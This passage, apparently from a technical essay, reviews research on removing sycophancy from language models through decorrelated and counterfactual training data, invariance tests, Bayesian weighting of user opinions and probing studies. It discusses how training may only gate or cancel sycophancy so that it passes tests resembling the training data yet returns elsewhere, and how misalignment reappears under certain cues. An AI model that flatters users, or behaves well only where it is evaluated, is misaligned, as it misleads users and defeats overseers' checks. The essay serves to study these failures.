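A gate needs something to detect, and Wei and colleagues' prompts would make this easy because they all come from professors of linguistics in the same fixed wording. More varied training prompts would make it harder, since a gate that covered enough different prompts would come close to setting $b$ to zero everywhere.

Experiments on a different problem suggest that models can learn something like a gate. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model associates the two. The remedies often eliminated the misbehaviour on standard tests, but it returned when prompts contained cues resembling the harmful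 examples. The rate was lower than before, so the remedies did more than gate the misbehaviour. The analogy is limited because those models misbehaved only in a special context, whereas a gate learned from decorrelated data would suppress sycophancy in a special context and leave it in place elsewhere.

The model could also learn to cancel the user's influence. Suppose we add a component with strength $c$, so that the opinion shifts the log-odds by $b + c$. Any $b$ and $c$ that add up to zero give a loss of 0.31, including $b = 2$ and $c = -2$. If the new component responds only to prompts like those in the training data, the sycophancy returns on other prompts, just as it does with a gate. If it responds everywhere, the model behaves as though $b$ were zero until something disrupts the new component.

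Gradient descent can easily reach such a solution. Since $b$ and $c$ affect the loss in the same way, they have the same gradient. Starting from $b = 2$ and $c = 0$, equal steps take them to 1 and −1. With nine extra components instead of one, $b$ ends at 1.8 and each of the others at −0.2. The user's opinion then has no effect on the answer, but $b$ keeps 90% of its original strength. Components in a real network would respond to different prompts and to different degrees, so the split would be less even.

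Researchers have reported something similar for toxic language. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after DPO had trained it to avoid toxic text. The training had barely changed individual weights, but many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that steered the model's internal state away from the regions that produce toxic output. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later studied four models and argued that quieting a few toxic neurons only partly explains DPO's effect. The details are unsettled, and neither study concerns sycophancy, but they suggest that cancellation can occur in practice.

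The model can also lower the loss by becoming more confident. If training raises $a$ from 1 to 5 and leaves $b$ at 2, the loss falls to about 0.02, well below the 0.31 from removing $b$ alone. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of 95% even when the user is wrong. The slope of the loss with respect to $b$ also shrinks to about a fifteenth of its original value, so training does little more to push $b$ toward zero. On a harder question, where the model's own evidence is still only 1, a mistaken user would have as much influence as before. This is a particular concern when the model already answers the training questions correctly, as in Wei and colleagues' method.

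*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives this situation its general name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples from the training domain. The study found such models in fields from medical imaging to language processing, and showed that they can behave very differently in deployment. We can't tell from a low loss which of these models training produced, although equal loss doesn't make them all equally likely.

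### From independent data to an invariant model

The argument for removal moves from a fact about the data to a conclusion about the model, and these need separate definitions. Let $Y$ now be the correct answer and $Z$ the user's opinion. They are independent in the data if

$$P(Y \mid Z) = P(Y)$$

This equation describes only how someone put the examples together, so it holds whatever the model learns from them.

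Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the corresponding property of a model. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, except perhaps on inputs that have zero probability. For sycophancy, this means that changing the user's opinion, and nothing else, never changes the answer.

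Veitch and colleagues mostly had in mind data such as product reviews, where it is hard to change a text's sentiment and nothing else. They therefore looked for a sign of invariance that researchers can measure without rewriting any text. An invariant model's predictions must be statistically independent of $Z$, either across all examples or among examples with the same label. Which condition applies depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and on how $Z$ and the label came to be associated. Training for the wrong condition may fail to produce invariance or throw away useful information.

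Passing this statistical test is "necessary but not sufficient" for invariance. A model could side with the user on half of its prompts and contradict the user on the other half. Averaged over many prompts with randomly assigned opinions, its answers would be independent of what users think, but every answer would change if the user's opinion did. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts the same limitation in its work on reward models, because it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise identical response of length 50.

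User opinions are easier to work with because a researcher can change "I agree" to "I disagree" and run the model again, which tests invariance directly on that prompt. If the answer changes on some new kind of prompt, the model isn't invariant there, but an answer that never changes can have several explanations. A gated model passes the test on every prompt that resembles its training data, and a model that cancels the opinion everywhere passes on all prompts. Counterfactual invariance is a property of the answers, so testing for it can't show whether the original pull toward the user's opinion is still present inside the model.

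The definition also has to be looser for models that write free text, since two good responses rarely match word for word. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They ask for the two responses to have similar conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone, but allow the wording to differ.

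They also show that GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, doesn't enforce even this looser requirement. It compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, never with responses to the other version. If the reward model gives higher scores to different qualities in each version, training can make the responses to the two versions less alike. Wang and colleagues use GRPO too, but their questions have fixed correct answers, so the same answer is rewarded whichever way the cue points. Requests for advice or feedback on an essay have no fixed correct answer to keep the reward consistent in this way.

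Demir and colleagues want invariance only for some pairs of prompts, because some requests call for different answers to different people. They label each pair according to whether the difference between the prompts matters to the task. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave it to the analyst to judge which associations are spurious. For user opinions, that judgement depends on how often users are right.

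### When the right weight is not zero

Suppose that users are right 80% of the time and form their opinions independently of the model. Bayes' rule then gives the opinion a weight of

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out the general result, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. If several judges are independent and we know the probability $p$ that each is right, the voting rule with the fewest errors gives each judge a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

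A weight of 1.39 on the user's opinion is enough to overturn the model's own evidence of 1. If this evidence is well calibrated, the model is right 73% of the time when it is this confident. When the user disagrees, the log-odds of the model's answer fall to $1 - 1.39 = -0.39$, a probability of about 40%, so the model should switch to the user's answer. Over many questions where the model is this confident, it would be right 73% of the time if it ignored users and 80% if it weighed their opinions correctly.

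In decorrelated data, users are right half of the time, so the correct weight for their opinions is $\ln(0.5/0.5)$, or zero. Training teaches the model this weight, which is wrong for real users who know more than the invented ones in the data. Wei and colleagues added to the problem by discarding every claim that the model misjudged on its own, so no user in their training data ever corrects a mistake by the model.

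This calculation also suggests a more precise measure of sycophancy, which is the difference between the model's pull toward the user's opinion and the pull that the user's accuracy justifies. The original pull of $b = 2$ would be right for users who are correct 88% of the time. For users who are correct 80% of the time, it is too strong by 0.61, and setting it to zero makes it too weak by 1.39. *BASIL* (2025) similarly measures, for language models, how far a user's belief shifts the model's stated probability and, separately, whether the shift takes that probability further from the one given by Bayes' rule.

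Bayes' rule is harder to apply in a real conversation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad point out that we usually don't know how confident the model was or how reliable the user is, and they use the rule as a standard for judging updates without assuming that models follow it. The independence assumption can also fail. A user who shares the model's misconception adds little evidence by agreeing with the model, and an objection that the same user repeats five times should count as one opinion.

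In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built a test in which the correct weight is known. Each puzzle has a hidden answer and some evidence of stated strength, and the prompt may also say how reliable the user is. A user's disagreement can therefore be useful evidence or worthless, depending on the stated reliability. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 60% of the time when a reliable user disagreed with it, and 54% of the time when the user was no better than chance. A smaller model in the same family did so 92% of the time in both cases. These models seem far too insensitive to reliability, and a single lower value of $b$ would not fix that.

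Yang and Yeung also fine-tuned the 7B model only on examples in which it should resist pressure. It then resisted every time on three kinds of phrasing absent from its training, so if it were tested only on new cues, its sycophancy would seem to have been removed. But when given good evidence for changing its answer, it did so only 1% of the time, compared with 88% before training. Fine-tuning on examples of both resisting and updating could teach the model to do both on familiar prompts, but the data had to specify both targets, and the model showed signs of having memorised the templates.

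## What counterfactual data did for earlier language models

Before anyone applied decorrelation to sycophancy, researchers had tried to stop language models from relying on other shortcuts by adding training examples in which the shortcut fails. Many used counterfactual augmentation, in which they copied an existing example, changed one feature, and updated the label if needed. Their results are the closest evidence we have on how well decorrelation works, but much of their data differed from anti-sycophancy data in a way that affects what we can predict from it.

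### Models that matched words instead of meanings

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The second method fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't entail the hypothesis.

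McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were judging entailment by matching words because MNLI, a standard training set, rewards that shortcut. Among the MNLI pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, they counted 2,158 that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. They built a test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates, half of which make the shortcut fail. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it scored at least 95% where the premise entailed the hypothesis. Where it didn't, BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three groups of templates, compared with 50% for guessing.

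A lack of grammatical knowledge probably doesn't explain these scores. Earlier work had found that BERT handles tasks that require telling subjects from objects, yet it always accepted that "The senators mentioned the artist" entails "The artist mentioned the senators". McCoy and colleagues concluded that the examples in MNLI had not made clear how to use this knowledge for inference. Flan-PaLM similarly endorsed sums that it could recognise as false.

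McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new sentence pairs built from the HANS templates. It scored 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI. But BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the templates, so they repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those. The results varied enormously:

| Template left out of the added data | Correct answer | BERT trained on MNLI alone, % | With the other templates added, % |
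|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| Relative clause on the object | Not entailed | 18 | 84 |
| Passive premise | Not entailed | 0 | 0 |
| Passive premise | Entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Clause after a word such as "because" | Entailed | 100 | 3 |

In the last two rows, the training destroyed correct behaviour. When the added data contained only passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT apparently learned that passive sentences never entail it. Wang and colleagues' model made a similar mistake when it learned to answer against a cue that was wrong in every training example.

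Some of the improvement carried over to quite different sentences. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons, such as whether one animal being no nastier than another means the reverse is also true. On the cases where word matching fails, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The added data seem to have weakened the word-matching shortcut in general without removing it.

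### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

The HANS templates target a shortcut that researchers already knew about. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, wanted a method that would also work on shortcuts nobody had noticed. They paid people to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. An editor might change only "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing". If the review contains the word "horror", that word now appears once with each label, so a model can no longer use it to guess the sentiment.

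Anti-sycophancy data reverse this procedure. They vary the cue and leave alone whatever makes the answer correct:

| | What the edit changes | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flipping edit | The part of the text that makes the label true | "captivating" becomes "mind numbing" | Changes from positive to negative |
| Label-preserving edit | A cue that should not affect the answer | "I agree" becomes "I disagree" | Stays the same |

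Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that edits that flip the label correct a model's insensitivity to changes that matter, while edits that keep the label correct its oversensitivity to changes that don't. Wei and colleagues' recipe assigns opinions at random and lets only the claim determine the target, so it has the effect of a label-preserving edit even though it doesn't include both versions of each prompt.

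### Gains on reviews, but not on inference

Label-flipping edits worked well for film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,700 original reviews plus an edited version of each, and compared them with classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier based only on which words a review contains.

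| Test data | SVM, originals only, % | SVM, with edits, % | BERT, originals only, % | BERT, with edits, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Both classifiers became slightly less accurate on ordinary film reviews and more accurate on text from other sources, as we would expect if they had stopped using quirks of the film data. BERT trained only on original reviews already classified most edited ones correctly, so it had relied less on those quirks.

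Kaushik and colleagues also considered whether a model might recognise edited reviews and treat them differently, much like the gate described in the previous section. A version of BERT trained to tell edited reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time, so the information needed for such a gate was available. But a gate is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because there were also gains on unedited texts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp.

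The same procedure did much less for natural language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used Kaushik and colleagues' inference examples, which came from a dataset called SNLI. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on three sets: 1,700 original examples, those examples plus their edited versions (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested each trained model on MNLI, which draws on more varied sources.

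Adding the edited examples to the originals helped, but adding the same number of ordinary examples helped just as much. The edited data were also less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary data. Huang and colleagues argue that if an edit takes about as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data, though they still recommend edits for building tests.

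RoBERTa did worse on one challenge set after training on the edited data than after training on either of the other two datasets, including the 1,700 originals alone. The challenge set adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the right answer but can fool a model that associates "not" with contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an association between negation and contradiction that was already in the originals.

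### How a partial edit hides useful features

Joshi and He explain these mixed results with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has three features:

$$x_1 = 0.6y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = 0.8y + \text{noise}, \qquad s = y + \text{noise}$$

The noise in each feature is independent and has variance 1. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are robust, which means their relation to the label holds everywhere. The feature $s$ is spurious, which means it predicts the label only in the training data. The result also covers features of other sizes and dimensions, but these numbers make it easy to follow.

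A linear model predicts $y$ from a weighted sum of the features. When trained on the original data by least squares, it gives the most weight to $s$, the best single predictor. Suppose an editor then flips the label of each example by changing both robust features, so that a typical positive example with features $(0.6, 0.8, 1)$ becomes a negative one with $(-0.6, -0.8, 1)$. In the combined data, $s$ is near 1 equally often for each label, so a model trained on that data gives $s$ no weight, even though the editor didn't know that $s$ was the shortcut.

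But there are often several ways to flip a label, and an editor who wants to change as little as possible will use only one. If the editor changes only $x_1$, the negative version is $(-0.6, 0.8, 1)$. The feature $x_2$ now also appears equally often with each label, so training can't distinguish it from a spurious feature. The table gives the resulting weights and the error, which is the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions when $s$ is pure noise.

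| Training data | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Weight on $s$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| With edits to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits to $x_1$ only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| With edits to $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.11 |

Editing only the weaker feature makes the model worse than leaving the data alone, while editing only the stronger one improves it. In general, let $q$ be the squared average size of the edited features, so that $q = 0.36$ for $x_1$, and scale the features so that $q = 1$ when the editor changes all the robust ones. The error after a partial edit is

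$$\frac{1-q}{2(1+q)}$$

This exceeds the original error of $1/6$ whenever $q$ is below $1/2$. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited features that arises because both follow the label. With the corrected threshold, harm is less common than they claim but still possible, as they conclude.

Label-preserving edits have a different effect in this model. If the editor reverses $s$ and keeps the label, $x_1$ and $x_2$ still predict the label and $s$ doesn't, so training produces the ideal weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0. Anti-sycophancy data therefore shouldn't cause a model to neglect good evidence in the question itself, which was the main problem with the older data.

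Anti-sycophancy data carry the equivalent risk if the editor overlooks a second cue. Suppose we replace $s$ with two spurious cues of sizes 0.6 and 0.8, and the editor reverses only the smaller one. The weight on that cue falls to zero, but the weight on the other rises from 0.27 to 0.30 because the model relies more on the information it has left. This happens only if the overlooked cue still predicts the label in the training data. Most cues never appear in Wei and colleagues' fixed template, so their data give the model no reason to rely on those cues more or less.

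### The same pattern in real edits

To test whether real models neglect unedited features, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing words or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary examples. But it scored lower than that model on word replacements (67.8% vs. 75.2%) and negations (55.0% vs. 69.3%).

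The harm did not appear in every experiment. On a dataset of yes/no reading questions, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every other type of edit. When Joshi and He increased the SNLI training data to 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edited, the model trained on insertions did at least as well as the baseline on every type of edit. It presumably kept learning from the ordinary examples about the features that the editors had left alone. Wei and colleagues also mixed in ordinary data, though in a much smaller proportion.

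The variety of edits mattered more than the number of edited examples. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. When they instead added more data of the same mixture, edited examples worked better than ordinary ones up to about 2,000 examples, then worse. Edited data also helped less when the model had stronger pretraining (initial training on a large corpus). It raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, the more strongly pretrained model, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

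Joshi and He confirmed that counterfactual edits can reinforce other shortcuts. Among SNLI examples with a negation in the hypothesis, a larger share were labelled contradictions in the edited data than in the original data. Training on the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Models scored below 10% on the HANS examples where word matching gives the wrong answer, whether or not their training data included edits, so the edits did not correct this well-known shortcut.

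The lesson about reinforcing other shortcuts does apply to label-preserving edits, because editors can accidentally introduce patterns such as the always-wrong users in Mytsyk and colleagues' training data.

### Changing only an identity word

Work on fairness is a closer precedent because it used edits that leave the label unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studied a toxic-comment classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The word "gay" had appeared relatively often in toxic training comments, so the classifier treated it as a sign of toxicity.

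They compared three remedies. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of each comment with a different identity word and the same label. Blindness replaces every identity word with one placeholder, so that the classifier can't tell which group a comment mentions. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the two versions of a comment get different scores:

$$\lambda\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

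Here $g$ gives the log-odds that a comment is toxic, $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions of the comment, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Consistency training for sycophancy uses the same idea.

In their summary, Garg and colleagues credit blindness and logit pairing with addressing the problem, but not augmentation. The two-number model from the previous section suggests a reason. In that model, the logit-pairing penalty would equal $2\lambda|b|$, where $b$ is the influence of the user's opinion, so it pushes $b$ toward zero equally hard however confident the model is. Augmentation relies on the ordinary loss, which pushes less as the model becomes more confident. But a model could also satisfy the penalty by cancelling the opinion's influence rather than removing it.

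Swapping one identity term for another sometimes should change the answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so forcing the classifier to score them equally could harm the group that the method is supposed to protect. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In one variant, they applied the penalty for unequal scores only to non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer of these pairs. A user's opinion creates the same kind of asymmetry when the user has relevant knowledge.

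The other complication is that a classifier might become fair only toward the groups on its training list. To test for this, Garg and colleagues trained on 35 identity words and held out 12 others. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that word swapping depends heavily on how complete the list is, and proposes a way to extend it automatically. User opinions are harder to cover than identity words, because no finite list contains every way of conveying an opinion.

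### Why an editor's guess can leave gaps

A long list of swaps can still miss some cases if the editor misreads the original text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier must judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. 90% of the reviewers are straightforward and sound positive about products they like and negative about products they dislike. The other 10% are sarcastic and sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like.

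An editor has to rewrite a positive-sounding review as if the reviewer felt the opposite. Most such reviews come from sincere people who liked the product, so the editor assumes this one does too and writes a negative-sounding version. But if the reviewer was sarcastic and disliked the product, the right rewrite would sound neutral. Because the editor always picks the likelier reading, no positive-sounding review gets a neutral counterpart. A classifier trained on these pairs learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but it can still treat a neutral tone differently.

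Counterfactual invariance means that changing only the cue never changes the answer. Mouli and colleagues prove that an editor who always guesses the most likely context can't in general guarantee it. Their solution is to have editors consider every likely context. An editor working on sycophancy, for example, might assume that users state opinions outright and write only "I agree" and "I disagree". Training on those examples wouldn't guarantee how the model responds to a user who conveys an opinion by asking "Surely you don't believe that?"

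Reddy, Dash and colleagues (2022) found in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that counterfactual images become harder to generate as the features become more entangled in the original data. This is less of a problem for anti-sycophancy data, since a program can replace "agree" with "disagree" without learning how opinions are expressed.

### Can a dataset be too balanced?

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) questions the strategy of removing correlations from training data. It begins with four phrases labelled by sentiment: "very good" is positive, "very bad" negative, "not good" negative and "not bad" positive. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good".

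Balancing pairs of words as well would put "not good" in texts with both labels, so the model could no longer learn what "not" does. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave the model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't know whether a dataset between these extremes can have no spurious correlations and still contain enough real information.

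Random assignment avoids this dilemma for a single cue. In Wei and colleagues' data, the user's opinion is independent of the correct answer and of everything else in the prompt, and the claim still determines the answer. Balancing the opinions by hand would be riskier. If users were always right about physics and always wrong about films, they could be right half the time overall, and a model could still learn to defer to them only on physics.

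Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing can remove knowledge that models need. Someone who asks who the president of the United States is, without giving a year, usually means the current one. A model should have such defaults, even though they are sometimes wrong, because people leave much of the context unsaid. The main exception they allow is social bias, where the harm of relying on a stereotype justifies discouraging the model from learning it. User opinions fall between useful defaults and social biases, since deferring to them can do harm but they are often the best evidence available. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather teach models to use more context, and to abstain or ask a question when they don't have enough. They accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization.

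### More varied edits, and a test on reward models

Defenders of counterfactual data have mostly responded by improving the edits or the training. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate looser edits that can change much more of the original text. Training sentiment classifiers on these edits improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. This fits Joshi and He's finding that variety matters.

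Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, kept the existing edits and changed the training. They call the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and suggest that it does less damage in sentiment analysis, where a text has few relevant features and an editor is likely to change most of them, which would explain why the edits helped more with reviews than with inference. They added two constraints to the training. One favours features that predict the label in both the original and the edited data, and the other encourages the model to represent the unchanged content of each pair similarly. Accuracy on unfamiliar data improved by 1.0% to 5.9%.

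Most of these experiments used classifiers far smaller than current chat models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applied counterfactual data to reward models, which score responses during preference training. It fine-tuned these models on new examples designed to make them disfavour five response features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The models' preference for all five fell, and their disagreement with human judgements fell by 22.8% for vagueness, 17.1% for jargon and 3.4% for length.

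For sycophancy, disagreement with human judgements rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before the training, the reward models already favoured sycophantic responses less often than people did, and the new data widened the gap. Human preferences are a poor standard here because people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, so the wider gap doesn't by itself mean that the reward models became worse at evaluating responses. It does show that data built to oppose a feature can keep reducing a model's preference for it even after it falls below the intended level. Balanced data are less prone to this because training on them stops rewarding further change once the feature no longer affects the answer.

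## What it means when a probe still finds the bias

Most tests of counterfactual data measure only a model's answers. Other researchers have trained probes on the internal states of debiased models and usually found that the unwanted feature is still there. This is the main evidence from older work that debiasing hides a bias without removing it, but a probe can find a feature that has no effect on the answer.

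### Word vectors that kept their gender associations

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, so embeddings absorb stereotypes. Researchers commonly measured the gender bias of a word $w$ by comparing its vector with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

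$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

Two debiasing methods greatly reduced this number. One removes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along a gender direction. The other trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in a single coordinate, which users can drop.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words that were most biased before debiasing, half toward each gender, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words after the first debiasing method and 85.6% after the second. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original bias for 88.9% of the test words after the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with over 98% before debiasing.

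The methods changed how each word related to "he" and "she" while barely changing how neutral words related to one another. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to female words but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

The methods for removing bias from word vectors looked successful because their designers used the same definition of bias to remove it and to test for it. A sycophancy test that resembles the training data has the same weakness. But word vectors don't make decisions, so any harm depends on how a later system uses them. A chat model produces the answer itself, so we can also check whether the bias a probe finds affects that answer.

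### Attributes that survive balanced data

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran an experiment closer to decorrelation in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, using data in which the author's race, inferred from dialect and location, was independent of sentiment. Balancing the data this way made race harder to read from the network's internal representation but left much of the information in place. A new classifier could still predict race from that representation with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 73.5% when race was predictive of sentiment in the training data and 50% for guessing.

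Elazar and Goldberg then tried to erase the attribute with adversarial training. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict race from the main network's representation, and trained the main network to predict sentiment while making the adversary's predictions fail. By the end, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than guessing. But when they froze the main network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets, it reached 56.0%. In three other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%. The main network had learned to prevent one particular adversary from predicting the attribute without discarding all the information about it. So if developers train a model against a sycophancy probe, that probe's later failure is weak evidence that the model has lost any of the information.

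### A bias that debiasing made easier to read

Debiasing can even make the unwanted feature more prominent. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, the inference dataset that rewards word matching, with several debiasing methods. In one of the most effective, a small model first learns the shortcuts in the data. The main model then trains on the same examples, but its loss on each one is multiplied by

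$$(1 - p_b)^\gamma$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that the small model gives to the correct answer and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the debiasing. Examples that a shortcut solves count for little, and examples where it fails count almost fully. This method reweights the data and adds no new examples, but like decorrelation it makes the shortcut less useful for reducing the loss.

Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear probe to read whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. They wanted to know how easily the probe could learn this as well as how accurate it became, so they used a measure based on data compression. Suppose we want to send a list of yes/no labels to someone who already has the model's internal representations. If we ignore the representations, each label costs one bit. Alternatively, we can send the labels in batches. After each batch, both sides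 train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ then costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident and correct predictions make the message shorter. The compression score is

$$C = \frac{\text{bits needed without the representations}}{\text{bits needed with the probe}}$$

A score of 1 means the representations did not help the probe. A high score means the probe learned to predict the labels accurately from relatively few examples.

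| BERT model | Accuracy on HANS items where word matching fails, % | Probe accuracy, % | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 59.7 | 1.4 |
| Pretrained only | – | 77.4 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 38.9 | 88.8 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuned with debiasing | 75.3 | 93.6 | 4.8 |

Debiasing nearly doubled accuracy on the items designed to make the shortcut fail, and the number of bits needed to send a label fell from about 0.31 to 0.21. Increasing $\gamma$ raised the compression score further. The baseline accuracy of 38.9% is imprecise because it averages five training runs with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. However, all eight debiased models in this comparison had higher compression scores than the ordinary fine-tuned model.

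However, a model can behave better without its bias becoming easier for a probe to read. The correlation between improved performance on hard items and compression was positive in six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias and negative in the other, with only six to eight models in each. On SNLI, another inference dataset, two methods raised accuracy on the HANS items while making word overlap slightly harder to read than in the ordinary model.

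A model might represent word overlap more clearly because it has learned when overlap is misleading. For instance, it could check word order more carefully when overlap is high. A component that cancels the effect of overlap would also need to detect it, so the higher compression score is also consistent with the view that the bias is only hidden. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is "not necessarily a bad trait".

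### Information that a model carries without using

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a feature that a probe can detect has to be useful for the task. They trained inference models on a part of MultiNLI in which every main verb was in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a model choose the answer. A probe on one of these models could still distinguish past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

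Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%. They also tested an artificial task where the model only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

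Pretraining also rewards a chat model for tracking who believes what, because this makes the next line of a debate or an interview easier to predict. Anti-sycophancy training on decorrelated data removes the reward for letting the user's opinion determine the answer, but it doesn't penalise the model for representing that opinion. We should therefore expect a probe to find the opinion whether training has removed the sycophancy or hidden it. We should also want the probe to find it, since a good model can still identify what its user thinks.

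### Erasing a feature to test whether it matters

One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to erase that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with grammatical properties in BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to read a property, removed the directions it used from the representations, and repeated this until new probes could do no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still identify the words in a sentence from the altered representations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

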